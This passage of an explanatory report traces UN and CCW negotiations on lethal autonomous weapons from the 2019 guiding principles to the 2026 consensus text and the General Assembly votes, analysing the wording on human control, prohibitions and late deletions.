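- Principles (a), (b) and (d) concern law and responsibility. Humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since they cannot transfer accountability to machines. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, for instance by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.
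- Principle (c) concerns the interaction of people and machines. It may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. Its "quality and extent" depend on such things as the operational context and what the weapon can do.
- Principles (e), (f) and (g) concern development. States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They should consider safeguards against hacking, the danger that terrorists acquire the weapon, and proliferation, and they should assess and reduce risks from the design stage onwards.
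- Principles (h) to (k) concern the policy debate. States should consider how the technology could help armies comply with the law. They should not describe it in human terms or hamper its peaceful uses. The CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which leaves room for other forums.

None of the eleven guiding principles specifies how much control a person must have. The word "control" occurs once in the list, as part of the chain of command and control, and "judgement" does not occur. Principle (b) keeps humans responsible, but a person can be responsible for a weapon without controlling it. For example, an army could appoint a commander to answer for everything a munition does without giving the commander any means of stopping it.

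In the earlier example, an officer sends a munition to look for radar trucks. Her army has done most of what the principles require if it has tested the weapon, reviewed its legality, protected it against hacking and put her under a responsible superior. That holds whether the munition searches ten kilometres of farmland or a hundred, and whether or not she can call it back. The law of war may still forbid the wider mission, but a lawyer objecting to it would have to rely on that law, because the principles contain no number or test that would help.

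The states knew about this gap. In the same year's report, the experts went slightly further and called human judgement "essential" to lawful use. They also listed the type and degree of human–machine interaction among the matters that needed clarifying, according to Digital Watch.

The principles are useful mainly for ruling out certain arguments. After 2019 a government could no longer easily claim that autonomous weapons were too new for existing law, or that a machine was to blame for a strike, because it had endorsed the opposite. All parties accepted the principles, including those that wanted no new rules. Doing so committed them to little that was new, since most of the principles restate duties they already had or describe good practice. The parties also endorsed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

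### The Sixth Review Conference

At their 2019 meeting, the parties gave the group two more years to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", the same wording used at the informal meeting in April 2016. They added that the recommendations were to help clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework", meaning both the rules for these weapons and the way armed forces apply them.

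The Group of Governmental Experts closed its 2020 round of work in April 2021 without a substantive report, and the chair issued a summary instead. In 2021 the group held three sessions over 20 working days, the most its mandate allowed, but could not agree on recommendations or even on how to describe its own deliberations. On the last day, 8 December, delegates were speaking about a "procedural report", as the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) shows.

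The Review Conference opened five days later. Many states and organisations wanted it to start work on binding rules, including a bloc of thirteen mostly Latin American states. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists the bloc's members, which include Argentina, Costa Rica and Uruguay, as well as Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

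They did not get a negotiating mandate. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding measures, and that the conference had ended on 17 December "without progress". The conference made no progress towards a treaty, but it did extend the expert group's work into 2022. In 2016 Russia had been the only objector, and it objected to the format of the talks. When the question became whether to negotiate binding rules, several of the best-armed states objected, including some that had supported the expert group from the start. A later section examines their reasons.

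### How the two-tier approach arose

Up to this point, much of the public argument had been about a complete ban, which nineteen states supported by the end of 2016. Others thought no new rule was necessary. Because the talks required consensus, neither side could prevail.

The two-tier approach was a compromise between them. States would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The idea has no single inventor. The first of the four options of 2018 already combined prohibitions with regulations. Going by Digital Watch's account of the chair's summary of April 2021, two of the points that he thought might find consensus correspond roughly to the two tiers. One was that using weapons is unlawful if nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. The other was that states must ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement, including by constraining the weapon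 and how it is used.

In May 2021 the ICRC adopted its position, which has the same two-part structure. France and Germany proposed their own version that year. It would have ruled out weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulated weapons with less autonomy.

The two-tier structure attracted states because it let everyone keep missile defences and still offered those who wanted a ban one for the worst cases. But agreeing on two tiers settles little until states decide which weapons to ban. A government can choose weapons it never wanted or weapons its army is about to buy.

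### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

That difference dominated the next two years of talks. In 2022 the group discussed binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing law, and an option to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons "on the basis of international humanitarian law". That phrase reflects the position of the United States and its partners.

In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed draft articles on that basis. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as weapons designed to attack civilians. For all other autonomous weapons, they set out measures to help people observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, such as limits on targets, duration and area. The sponsors wrote the text as articles but did not commit themselves to a treaty.

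States from the bloc of thirteen and others proposed a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. This binding text would have prohibited weapons that operated without meaningful human control, even if a particular attack with one complied with existing law. Pakistan also proposed a binding instrument.

The two drafts would treat the munition without a recall link differently. Under the draft articles, a lawyer would ask whether the officer can use it against radar trucks without breaking the law of war, and over empty farmland she probably can. Under the draft protocol, the lawyer would first have to ask whether she has meaningful control over it once it is in the air, and the missing link would count against that. Supporters of the protocol could say that the draft articles prohibited only what the law already prohibited. The sponsors of the articles could fairly answer that a new test whose meaning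 was disputed might forbid weapons that harm no more civilians than the alternatives.

The group did not settle this, but its May 2023 report adopted some of what the proposals had in common. According to the report, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and they should train the operators. They must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. Every delegation accepted the report. Two years earlier, such constraints had been only a possible element in a chair's summary.

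### The mandate of November 2023

The annual meeting of 15–17 November 2023 had to decide what the group would do next. It lost more than a day because Russia blocked confirmation of the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Delegates then worked informally, which shut observers, international organisations and campaigners out of much of the substantive work. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records only that the parties reached no consensus on the rules, without naming Russia. A state can therefore slow the talks through procedure without taking a position on weapons.

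Even so, the parties agreed on a mandate on the last day. It replaced one from November 2022, under which the group was to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Nearly every phrase of the new text shows what one side gained or the other kept:

- **"further consider and formulate"**. To formulate is to write text, which is more than the exploring of 2016 and 2019. It is less than to negotiate, the verb that supporters of a treaty wanted. "Further consider" allowed reluctant states to treat the new work as a continuation of the old.
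- **"by consensus"**. A separate paragraph of the same decision already required the group to work and report by consensus. The repetition confirmed that the rule covered each element, as well as the report as a whole.
- **"a set of elements"**. The group was to draft parts, not a complete agreement, which suited the opponents of a treaty.
- **"of an instrument"**. This was the main gain for the other side. The mandates of 2013, 2019 and 2022 had spoken of questions, options and measures, and none had contained the word "instrument". The group now had a single document to work towards.
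- **"without prejudging its nature"**. These words took back part of that gain, because they left the instrument's legal force open.
- **"and other possible measures"**. The phrase survived from the 2022 mandate. It kept a place for results outside any instrument, such as a collection of good practices.
- **"emerging technologies in the area of"**. Ten years after Cuba tried to remove the reference to emerging technologies, it was still there. The group was to address technologies, and the mandate left open which existing weapons that included.
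- **"taking into account the example of existing Protocols"**. The existing protocols are binding, so this favoured the supporters of a sixth. But the group only had to take the example into account.
- **"proposals presented by High Contracting Parties"**. The draft articles and the draft protocol came in on equal terms, and neither became the basis of the work.
- **"building upon the recommendations and conclusions of the Group"**. The group could not simply discard what it had agreed since 2017. The phrase protected the limits on targets and duration, and equally the guiding principles with all that they leave open.

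The 2023 text calls for legal, military and technological expertise. The 2019 mandate had also instructed the experts to bear "ethical considerations" in mind, but the 2023 text omits those words. The omission is at least noticeable, because campaigners and several governments had always treated the delegation of killing to machines as primarily an ethical question.

The mandate also set a timetable under which the group should finish "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025", but its report was due at the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots saw this as a plan to hold on to the subject for three years and keep the General Assembly, which had just taken its first vote on it, from making progress. The campaign was guessing at motives, but 2026 was also the year by which the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president had asked for a finished treaty. Stop Killer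 Robots did see a benefit in the long mandate, because with the CCW's work secure until 2026, nobody could still claim that talks elsewhere would endanger it.

The parties had reserved the chair for the Eastern European group of states, but it went to the Dutch ambassador, In den Bosch. The drafting began under him in March 2024.

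## What did the 2026 consensus text keep, and what was cut from it?

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026, ending drafting that began in March 2024. The report contains an agreed description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a requirement for control and human judgement. Before adopting it, states removed a ban on making and transferring unlawful systems, the references to ethics and to law beyond humanitarian law, and a requirement that systems be predictable and explainable. That last requirement was only a few months old, so how much the text shrank depends partly on which earlier draft is used for comparison.

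### From rolling text to final report

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 collected the wording on which the GGE on LAWS had "provisionally found consensus". The group's condition was that no paragraph had consensus until the whole text did, so any state could reopen any paragraph until the final night.

The chair, In den Bosch, issued a revised version on 5 June 2026, built it into a draft final report on 7 July, and circulated separate suggestions for compromise on 11 August. He gave these dates when he opened the last session on 31 August, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), and warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. He presented a new draft on Thursday, 3 September. On Friday evening, with work unfinished, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction under which a meeting that runs past midnight still ends on its last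 scheduled day. This is why *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, dates the report to 4 September, while Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to Saturday the 5th.

The table compares the December draft with the September result. The September entries are based on the chair's explanations of 3 and 4 September, Turkey's statement shortly before the adoption, and Human Rights Watch's account of the final report.

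| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | A system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator | A system that "is capable of" this, with a new sentence on a "specific group of targets" | Weapons sent against a group that people picked themselves fall outside |
| Application of the law | Humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used" | No reference to technology | Very small, since the law covers all weapons anyway |
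| Prohibitions on use | No use "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law remain | Little change in substance |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" unlawful systems | Deleted | The text no longer restrains production and trade |
| Control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | "Control and human judgment", for compliance with humanitarian law | More room for technical controls and for decisions made before launch |
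| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted | Commanders assess only legality |
| Limits on the mission | Limits on targets, duration, area and "the number of engagements" | Limits that essentially follow the group's 2023 report | A cap on the number of attacks is less certain |
| Life cycle | States ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limitations | States ensure that people can understand them | A state has to make understanding possible, not verify it |
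| Accountability | "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents | Shorter wording, tied to each state's own obligations | More national discretion |

### Which weapons the text covers

Diplomats call their working definition of these weapons a "characterization". The longest dispute about it concerned the verb "identify". In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to describe the weapons as systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group dropped "identify" in May 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, but restored it by December. Varella reports that delegations spent part of the last day of the September 2025 session on wording the ICRC had suggested for the weapons' critical functions.

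The verb "identify" has two possible meanings here. In the technical sense, it means matching sensor data to a stored description, which adds nothing to the definition because every autonomous weapon does this. In the legal sense, it may mean establishing that a target is lawful, and an army could claim that its officer did so before launch, when she chose the description. If a system must perform all three functions to count as autonomous, the legal reading would let many weapons escape the definition. The 2024 text avoided this problem by using "and/or", which made identification optional. The December draft required all three functions, but it also said that preset target parameters do not exclude a system from the definition. That clause removes most of the loophole, because an officer who loads a description of radar trucks has only set parameters.

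The Lieber Institute finds it striking that states argued for two years about "identify" but gave little attention to "select". Selection is the more important function because it distinguishes an autonomous weapon from software that advises a commander and from a missile aimed at a target someone has already chosen.

The September text addresses selection in a new sentence about a "specific group of targets", meaning one that the attackers have picked themselves. The chair proposed the word "specific" late in the process, and Nigeria spoke in favour of it, according to a United Nations transcript. The radar munition therefore appears to fall outside the characterization when the officer sends it against one battery she has located, but inside it when she sends it to search the whole square. The brigade that uses drones to chase a scattered tank formation would also have a good argument that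 the drones are not autonomous weapons in the UN's sense.

This brings the UN wording close to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. It also fits poorly with the chair's other explanation, that a system's capability decides whether it counts. A munition that can search a whole square for radars keeps that ability when an officer assigns it three trucks as targets. The title of the EJIL: Talk! article asks whether the states reached "Consensus Without Agreement", which is a fair question here because governments can accept the same two sentences and still classify the same mission differently.

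Supporters of a broad definition won one argument. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record on Friday evening that the group had considered proposals to make the characterization depend on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

### Humanitarian law and the prohibitions

The December draft prohibited states from using systems that are by nature indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, or that are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibited them from using a system whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and from directing any system at civilians or civilian objects. Human Rights Watch counts the final report's restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law among its positive elements, though it criticises much of the rest.

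The prohibitions, which began with "It is prohibited" in December, seem to have been reworded with "must". On the last evening, Turkey listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use "must", and those numbers had belonged to prohibitions in the July draft. Treaties usually impose duties with "shall". A reluctant government can accept "must" more easily because it can read the word as a reminder of duties it already has, which is how Turkey said it understood the word.

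The largest deletion was a paragraph on production and trade. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody can use lawfully. They could keep only the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, and were to destroy those afterwards. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he told delegates that "shall" was unacceptable to some of them because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He added that the matter could return in future negotiations.

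Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not oppose the text because of it. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that buyers divert such systems to others. The deleted paragraph had a precedent in the CCW, whose protocol on blinding lasers prohibits transferring those weapons as well as using them. Without the paragraph, the elements do not bar a company from building an indiscriminate hunting munition or its government from exporting it. They restrict only its use. Other law, such as export rules or the duty to review new weapons, may still prevent this. But a restriction on use takes effect only in wartime, when the stocks already exist and the pressure to use them is greatest.

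States also disagreed over which law the text should mention. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law (IHL), where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The December draft required states to use the weapons "in accordance with IHL" and referred to international law more broadly in the next paragraph, on judgement and control. By the final week, the paragraph on use also referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch welcomed this in a statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some of the wording cut from the final version had therefore been added only that summer.

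Early in the final week, Bangladesh argued for the wider phrase because the legality of an attack can also depend on human rights, state responsibility and the law on when states may use force. Israel replied that the paragraph dealt with armed conflict and that the phrase risked bringing in obligations from other legal regimes. The United States proposed a formula that Canada supported. The United Kingdom found it consistent with the convention's preamble and thought it would cover all relevant obligations, according to the transcript of that session (United Nations, 2026). On Thursday the chair took wording from the preamble, which every party had accepted when it joined the convention. Other law still applies whether or not the elements mention it, so the narrower reference matters mostly to later negotiators, who would have to argue again for including human rights law, for instance to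 cover police use of such a system outside war.

### Control and human judgement

In December the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's August suggestions changed it to "control and human judgement", in which "human" modifies only "judgement". Turkey still used this order when it described the text on the last evening.

Israel had asked for such a change. Its delegate said that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could be taken to mean that somebody must control the system continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement by designing a system, planning a mission and deciding to activate the system. The United Kingdom's reason was different. It argued that judgement has to remain human, but that human mechanisms are only one part of control because armed forces also control weapons by technical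 means and through rules of governance. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control".

The difference is modest for the radar munition. A person sets a timer that ends the search after 40 minutes, which is a form of control even though nobody has to watch it work. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. The draft also said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh wanted to prevent indirect control from becoming so remote that it is only a formality.

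One proposed edit went much further and would have required that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Its delegate said a demand for constant control seemed to contradict "the very notion of autonomy". This objection is strong for a gun that has to stop missiles, but weaker for a munition that circles for 40 minutes, because an officer has time to call it back. A rule could have distinguished between the two by speed or duration, but the delegations wanted a sentence that fitted every system.

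The ICRC agreed with the reluctant states that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It said people have to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack, which they can do by choosing when, where and against what they release it. But the ICRC concluded that if control works through limits on the mission, those limits cannot be optional.

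The December draft had five such measures, which concerned the chain of command, the scale of the operation, changes to mission parameters, deactivation, and a restriction to military objects within a defined perimeter. By July the list had four sub-paragraphs. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked for a future treaty to restrict the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as radar trucks. An object that is military only because of its location or use, such as a bridge, may have become civilian again by the time a munition detects it.

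The August suggestions also omitted the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. The omission doesn't matter for a loitering munition, which can strike only once, but a reusable drone with forty small bombs could make forty separate attacks authorized by one launch decision. On Thursday the chair said his revised wording on limits was essentially that of the group's 2023 report, with some clarification.

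Delegations disagreed as much about the status of the measures as about their content. Canada held that the measures depend on the context, that they are not existing obligations, and that a state need not take all of them. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" made the safeguards optional. The ICRC considered every measure necessary, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so delegations had no such limit to object to.

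The 2026 consensus text kept the rule on mission parameters, which bars a system from changing its mission in an important way by itself. Turkey accepted the rule on the understanding that a system can still act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. The text cut the December wording on ethics, under which states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when a human assessed the legal obligations. Few commanders would have known how to apply those words, so their deletion matters more for the debate than for military practice. Nothing in the measures on control now reflects the objection of campaigners who oppose machines killing people, even lawfully.

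### Measures over the life of a weapon

The fourth part of the December draft covered what states should do before they deploy a system and for as long as they keep it. They should review its legality, test it realistically, train its users, and reduce both biased data and automation bias. They should also review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the system finds and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots had wanted to delete the word "significant", since it lets a government decide that an update is too small to review. In September the chair standardised on "material" as the more precise term, but it still lets a government make that decision.

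Between December and July the group's draft gained a provision that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) read this together with the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can limit, and said that the two put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. For the radar munition, the four words would mean roughly the following:

- The officer can foresee how the munition will react to what it meets (*predictability*).
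- It reacts in that way nearly every time (*reliability*).
- Investigators can later reconstruct what it detected and did (*traceability*).
- Someone can state why it chose this truck (*explainability*).

The husky classifier described earlier would fail the last test for anyone who saw only its label, and it would probably fail the first test when there was no snow.

Some delegations objected that these are not agreed terms of humanitarian law and that states have no shared interpretation of them. The chair acknowledged the objection on Thursday but kept the paragraph, with added explanations, because many other delegations considered it very important. According to Human Rights Watch, all four terms are missing from the final report.

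Unlike artillery, software may respond to things its users don't know about, and the four terms addressed that problem. The objection to them still has some force, because armies have fired artillery for a century without a treaty that defines reliability, and it is hard to say what explanation of a neural network's choice would satisfy a court. The text keeps a weaker duty on understanding. In December it required states to ensure that people understand what a system can and cannot do. The chair changed this on Thursday because understanding is difficult to ensure, and the text now asks states only to ensure that a system *can* be understood. A manual that the officer never read might meet the new standard, unless the provisions on training require more.

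Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development. The December draft had required states to take all its prohibitions and measures into account at those stages. An engineer who chooses training images for a classifier may influence the outcome of an attack more than the officer who launches the munition two years later. The final text kept legal reviews, which normally take place before an army fields a weapon, so it still covers part of the period before deployment.

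### Responsibility and accountability

The fifth part changed least. States agreed in 2019 that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, and the December draft repeated this. The draft also required states to suppress violations and to maintain effective ways of investigating incidents. On Thursday Armenia welcomed the references to human responsibility, accountability and a responsible chain of command that remained in the text.

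The chair shortened two paragraphs near the end, where the December draft deals with these duties. He said that one now contained only what was necessary, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", and that both reflected states' differing obligations. The change will make little difference in states that already investigate suspected war crimes, but when a state does not, other governments will have less detailed wording to cite.

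### The last two days

At midday on Thursday the text seemed nearly finished. South Korea was ready to accept it as it was, France and Canada said much the same, and Brazil called it a "landing zone". Switzerland called it the minimum basis for continuing and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Austria also considered it a minimum.

The four terms on predictability were in Thursday's draft but had been cut by Saturday morning. If the automatic transcripts have the paragraph numbers right, the elements also lost at least two paragraphs in little more than a day, through deletion or merger. They ran to at least paragraph 47 on Thursday, but on Friday evening Turkey cited paragraph 46(a) as part of the recommendations, which come after the elements. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the states' work had been "substantially diluted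 in the last hours".

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Reuters reports that both opposed some of the language, and that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. In the public sessions, Israel, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore also asked for changes that loosened the paragraphs on law or control, though each gave reasons specific to the wording, and Canada would have preferred to keep the older phrase on judgement. Russia spoke about procedure at the opening, and accepted the rules of the meeting on the condition that non-governmental groups made no accusations against states.

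Nobody outside the room knows for certain who demanded the final cuts, because the chair moved the paragraphs on use and control into an informal meeting on Thursday night and there was no formal session on Friday morning.

Several supporters of a treaty accepted the cuts because the text was not a treaty. Portugal said this allowed more flexibility. Brazil expected future work to settle the question of manufacture and transfer, and Human Rights Watch had said on 1 September that its additional demands could wait for negotiations. Accepting the cuts was reasonable if negotiations came soon. Otherwise the weaker text would remain the most that all parties had accepted. Brazil, France, Panama and Mexico pointed to cuts when the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference discussed the report later in September. France had said before the last round of deletions that it could accept the text.

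### Does the text add anything to existing law?

The 2026 consensus text formally adds nothing, since its elements have no legal force. Turkey put this on record before the text was adopted, and also did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument.

Most of the prohibitions would add little to existing law, even in a treaty. International humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, and the paragraph on effects that nobody can limit applies only "as required by IHL". A lawyer trying to stop the radar munition could make nearly the same case without the 2026 text.

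The provisions on legal reviews might add something for states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, such as Turkey and the United States. Article 36 of that 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims obliges its parties to review new weapons. If every CCW party accepts a text that uses the word "must" in its paragraph on reviews, others could later cite it as evidence that the duty applies to everyone. Turkey evidently saw this risk and put on record that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. It added that its consent does not acknowledge any rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

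The measures on control are the most likely source of new law. No treaty currently requires commanders to limit how long an autonomous weapon searches or to prevent it from rewriting its own mission. The ICRC argues that such limits follow from existing duties and reflect what armed forces already do, but Canada denies that they are existing obligations. A binding version would create new duties if Canada is right, and would make existing duties easier to check if the ICRC is right, which would still help officers plan missions and courts judge them.

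The strongest argument for the text is that it goes further than the group's earlier results. The 2019 principles did not define the weapons and mentioned control only as part of a chain of command. In 2026 all parties, including those that oppose a treaty, accepted a characterization of the weapons and a set of paragraphs that connect control to lawful use. The chair called the result "monumental", which is too strong for a non-binding document with so many late deletions. But the United States also valued the characterization and the paragraphs on human control, so approval was not limited to those who ran the process. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, more modestly called it "an important step", in a post that The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reproduces.

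### The two recommendations and the count of states

The first of the report's two closing recommendations to the Seventh Review Conference is to endorse the set of elements. Endorsement would have given the text more political weight but no legal force. Turkey called the qualifications attached to the recommendations essential to its consent.

The second is to decide, by consensus, on the "modalities" of the group's future work. This assumes that the work will continue, and it avoids the word "negotiate". It also restates the consensus rule for the decision that most divided the parties.

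By then a majority of the convention's parties wanted to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil had presented a joint position on behalf of 42 states that considered the draft elements ready for formal negotiations. Article 36 noted that the group included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not the United Kingdom. The number of supporting states passed 70 in March 2026. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, and by the end of the September session there were 76 supporting states, including 70 parties.

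Support from seventy of the 128 parties, about 55 per cent, is not enough under the consensus rule. The growth is still informative because these governments endorsed negotiations on a particular draft, not only the general idea of a treaty. Many did so before the last cuts, but Human Rights Watch judged even the shortened text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Review Conference instead agreed to two more years of work, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

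## What have the General Assembly resolutions added?

The General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, and its First Committee has approved one on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first three led to a report by the Secretary-General, two days of talks open to every UN member, and a public record of how governments vote. They created no new rules and did not order negotiations. The 2026 text called for negotiations but could not oblige anyone to start them.

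Vote totals in the First Committee differ from those in the full Assembly some weeks later, and press reports often confuse the two. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 | 1 November 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 December 2023: 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Resolution 79/62 | 5 November 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 December 2024: 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
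| Resolution 80/57 | 6 November 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 December 2025: 164–6–7 | Completion of the Geneva elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Text of autumn 2026 | October 2026: 163 for, 5 against | Usually votes in December | Negotiations on rules |

The December 2024 resolution received 166 votes in favour, which Human Rights Watch called a record and a sign of growing support, but most of the growth came from higher attendance. In the full Assembly, 167 states recorded a vote in 2023 and 184 in 2024, while the share in favour slipped from 91 to 90 per cent. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, lists the five states that raised the total from 161 in committee to 166: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. From 2023 to 2025 the share in favour stayed between 90 and 93 per cent in both the committee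 and the full Assembly, so support had little room to grow after the first vote.

### The deadline of 2026

In October 2023, shortly before that first vote, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). He and the ICRC president renewed the call in 2026, and the campaign announced it under the headline "A Moral Red Line".

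The demand had softened in the meantime. In resolution 79/62 the Assembly noted Secretary-General Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations", but a year later, in resolution 80/57, it noted his calls to "commence" them. In a video message to the Review Conference in November 2026, he asked states to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument. A news report carried by Texas Public Radio that month gave 2026 as the year by which Guterres wanted negotiations to begin. States had neither begun nor concluded negotiations by the deadline.

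The Assembly never endorsed Guterres's deadline. It "noted" his call, recording that he had made it, and a government can accept that wording without agreeing with him. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and no resolution obliges his successor to set a new date.

### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

Austria and 42 other states sponsored the 2023 resolution. In it, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the problems autonomous weapons raise, and named the risks of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on the views of governments and others, and put the subject on its 2024 agenda. The resolution did not call for negotiations.

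The United States voted for this resolution in committee, while China, Israel and Iran abstained, according to the German newspaper nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. Russia and India voted against. Egypt voted in favour and said afterwards that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. States later cut ethical objections of this kind from the Geneva text.

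The Secretary-General's report appeared in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, it drew on 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries, and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. It covered humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. The report is mainly useful as a reference, because the Assembly had asked for a record of views and had not asked anyone to reconcile them.

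### The second resolution and the New York consultations

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the next resolution would start negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, vigorous opposition from a small number of states, above all the United States, prevented this. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) likewise attributes the narrowing of the text to demands from a few highly militarised states. Belarus, North Korea and Russia still voted against the narrowed version.

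Resolution 79/62 provided for two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the Geneva experts had not covered in detail. The sponsors took care not to set up a rival to the Geneva talks, and the text required the consultations to be "in full complementarity" with the expert group and to support its mandate.

In May 2025, 96 states attended the consultations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). All UN members, observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could take part. States outside the CCW, which can attend the Geneva talks but not decide their outcome, had the same standing as everyone else.

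The agenda was also wider. Human Rights Watch lists ethics, human rights law, proliferation and regional stability among the concerns that earlier talks had neglected. In the example of the munition that hunts radar trucks, the Geneva drafts mostly deal with whether the officer can use it lawfully. A delegate in New York could also ask whether neighbouring countries would buy similar munitions in response, whether a militia might obtain one, and what law would apply if police used it in peacetime.

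But the participants could not adopt anything. Russia complained in November 2025 that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The remark about numbers is somewhat unfair, since 96 states are half the UN's membership and Russia opposed the resolution that convened the meeting. Its complaint about repetition is more plausible, because two days of statements with no draft under discussion gave governments little reason to change their positions.

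### The third resolution, paragraph by paragraph

Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), has four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly decides or requests. In the first, the Assembly underlines that the subject needs a comprehensive approach and encourages "further exchanges". In the second, it stresses the urgent need to deal with these weapons within the CCW and to bring more states into that convention. In the third, it calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the fourth, it puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

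The text does not provide for another round of consultations. Stop Killer Robots regretted that it mentions exchanges without specifying their form or function. In a separate resolution the same day, the Assembly scheduled exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly.

The United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The official UN record lists every state's vote. The table shows how five states voted on the six paragraphs most relevant here.

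| Paragraph | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law applies, including human rights law | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate a binding instrument | Against | Against | Abstained | For | Against |
| Recalls his report and the New York consultations | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For | Abstained |
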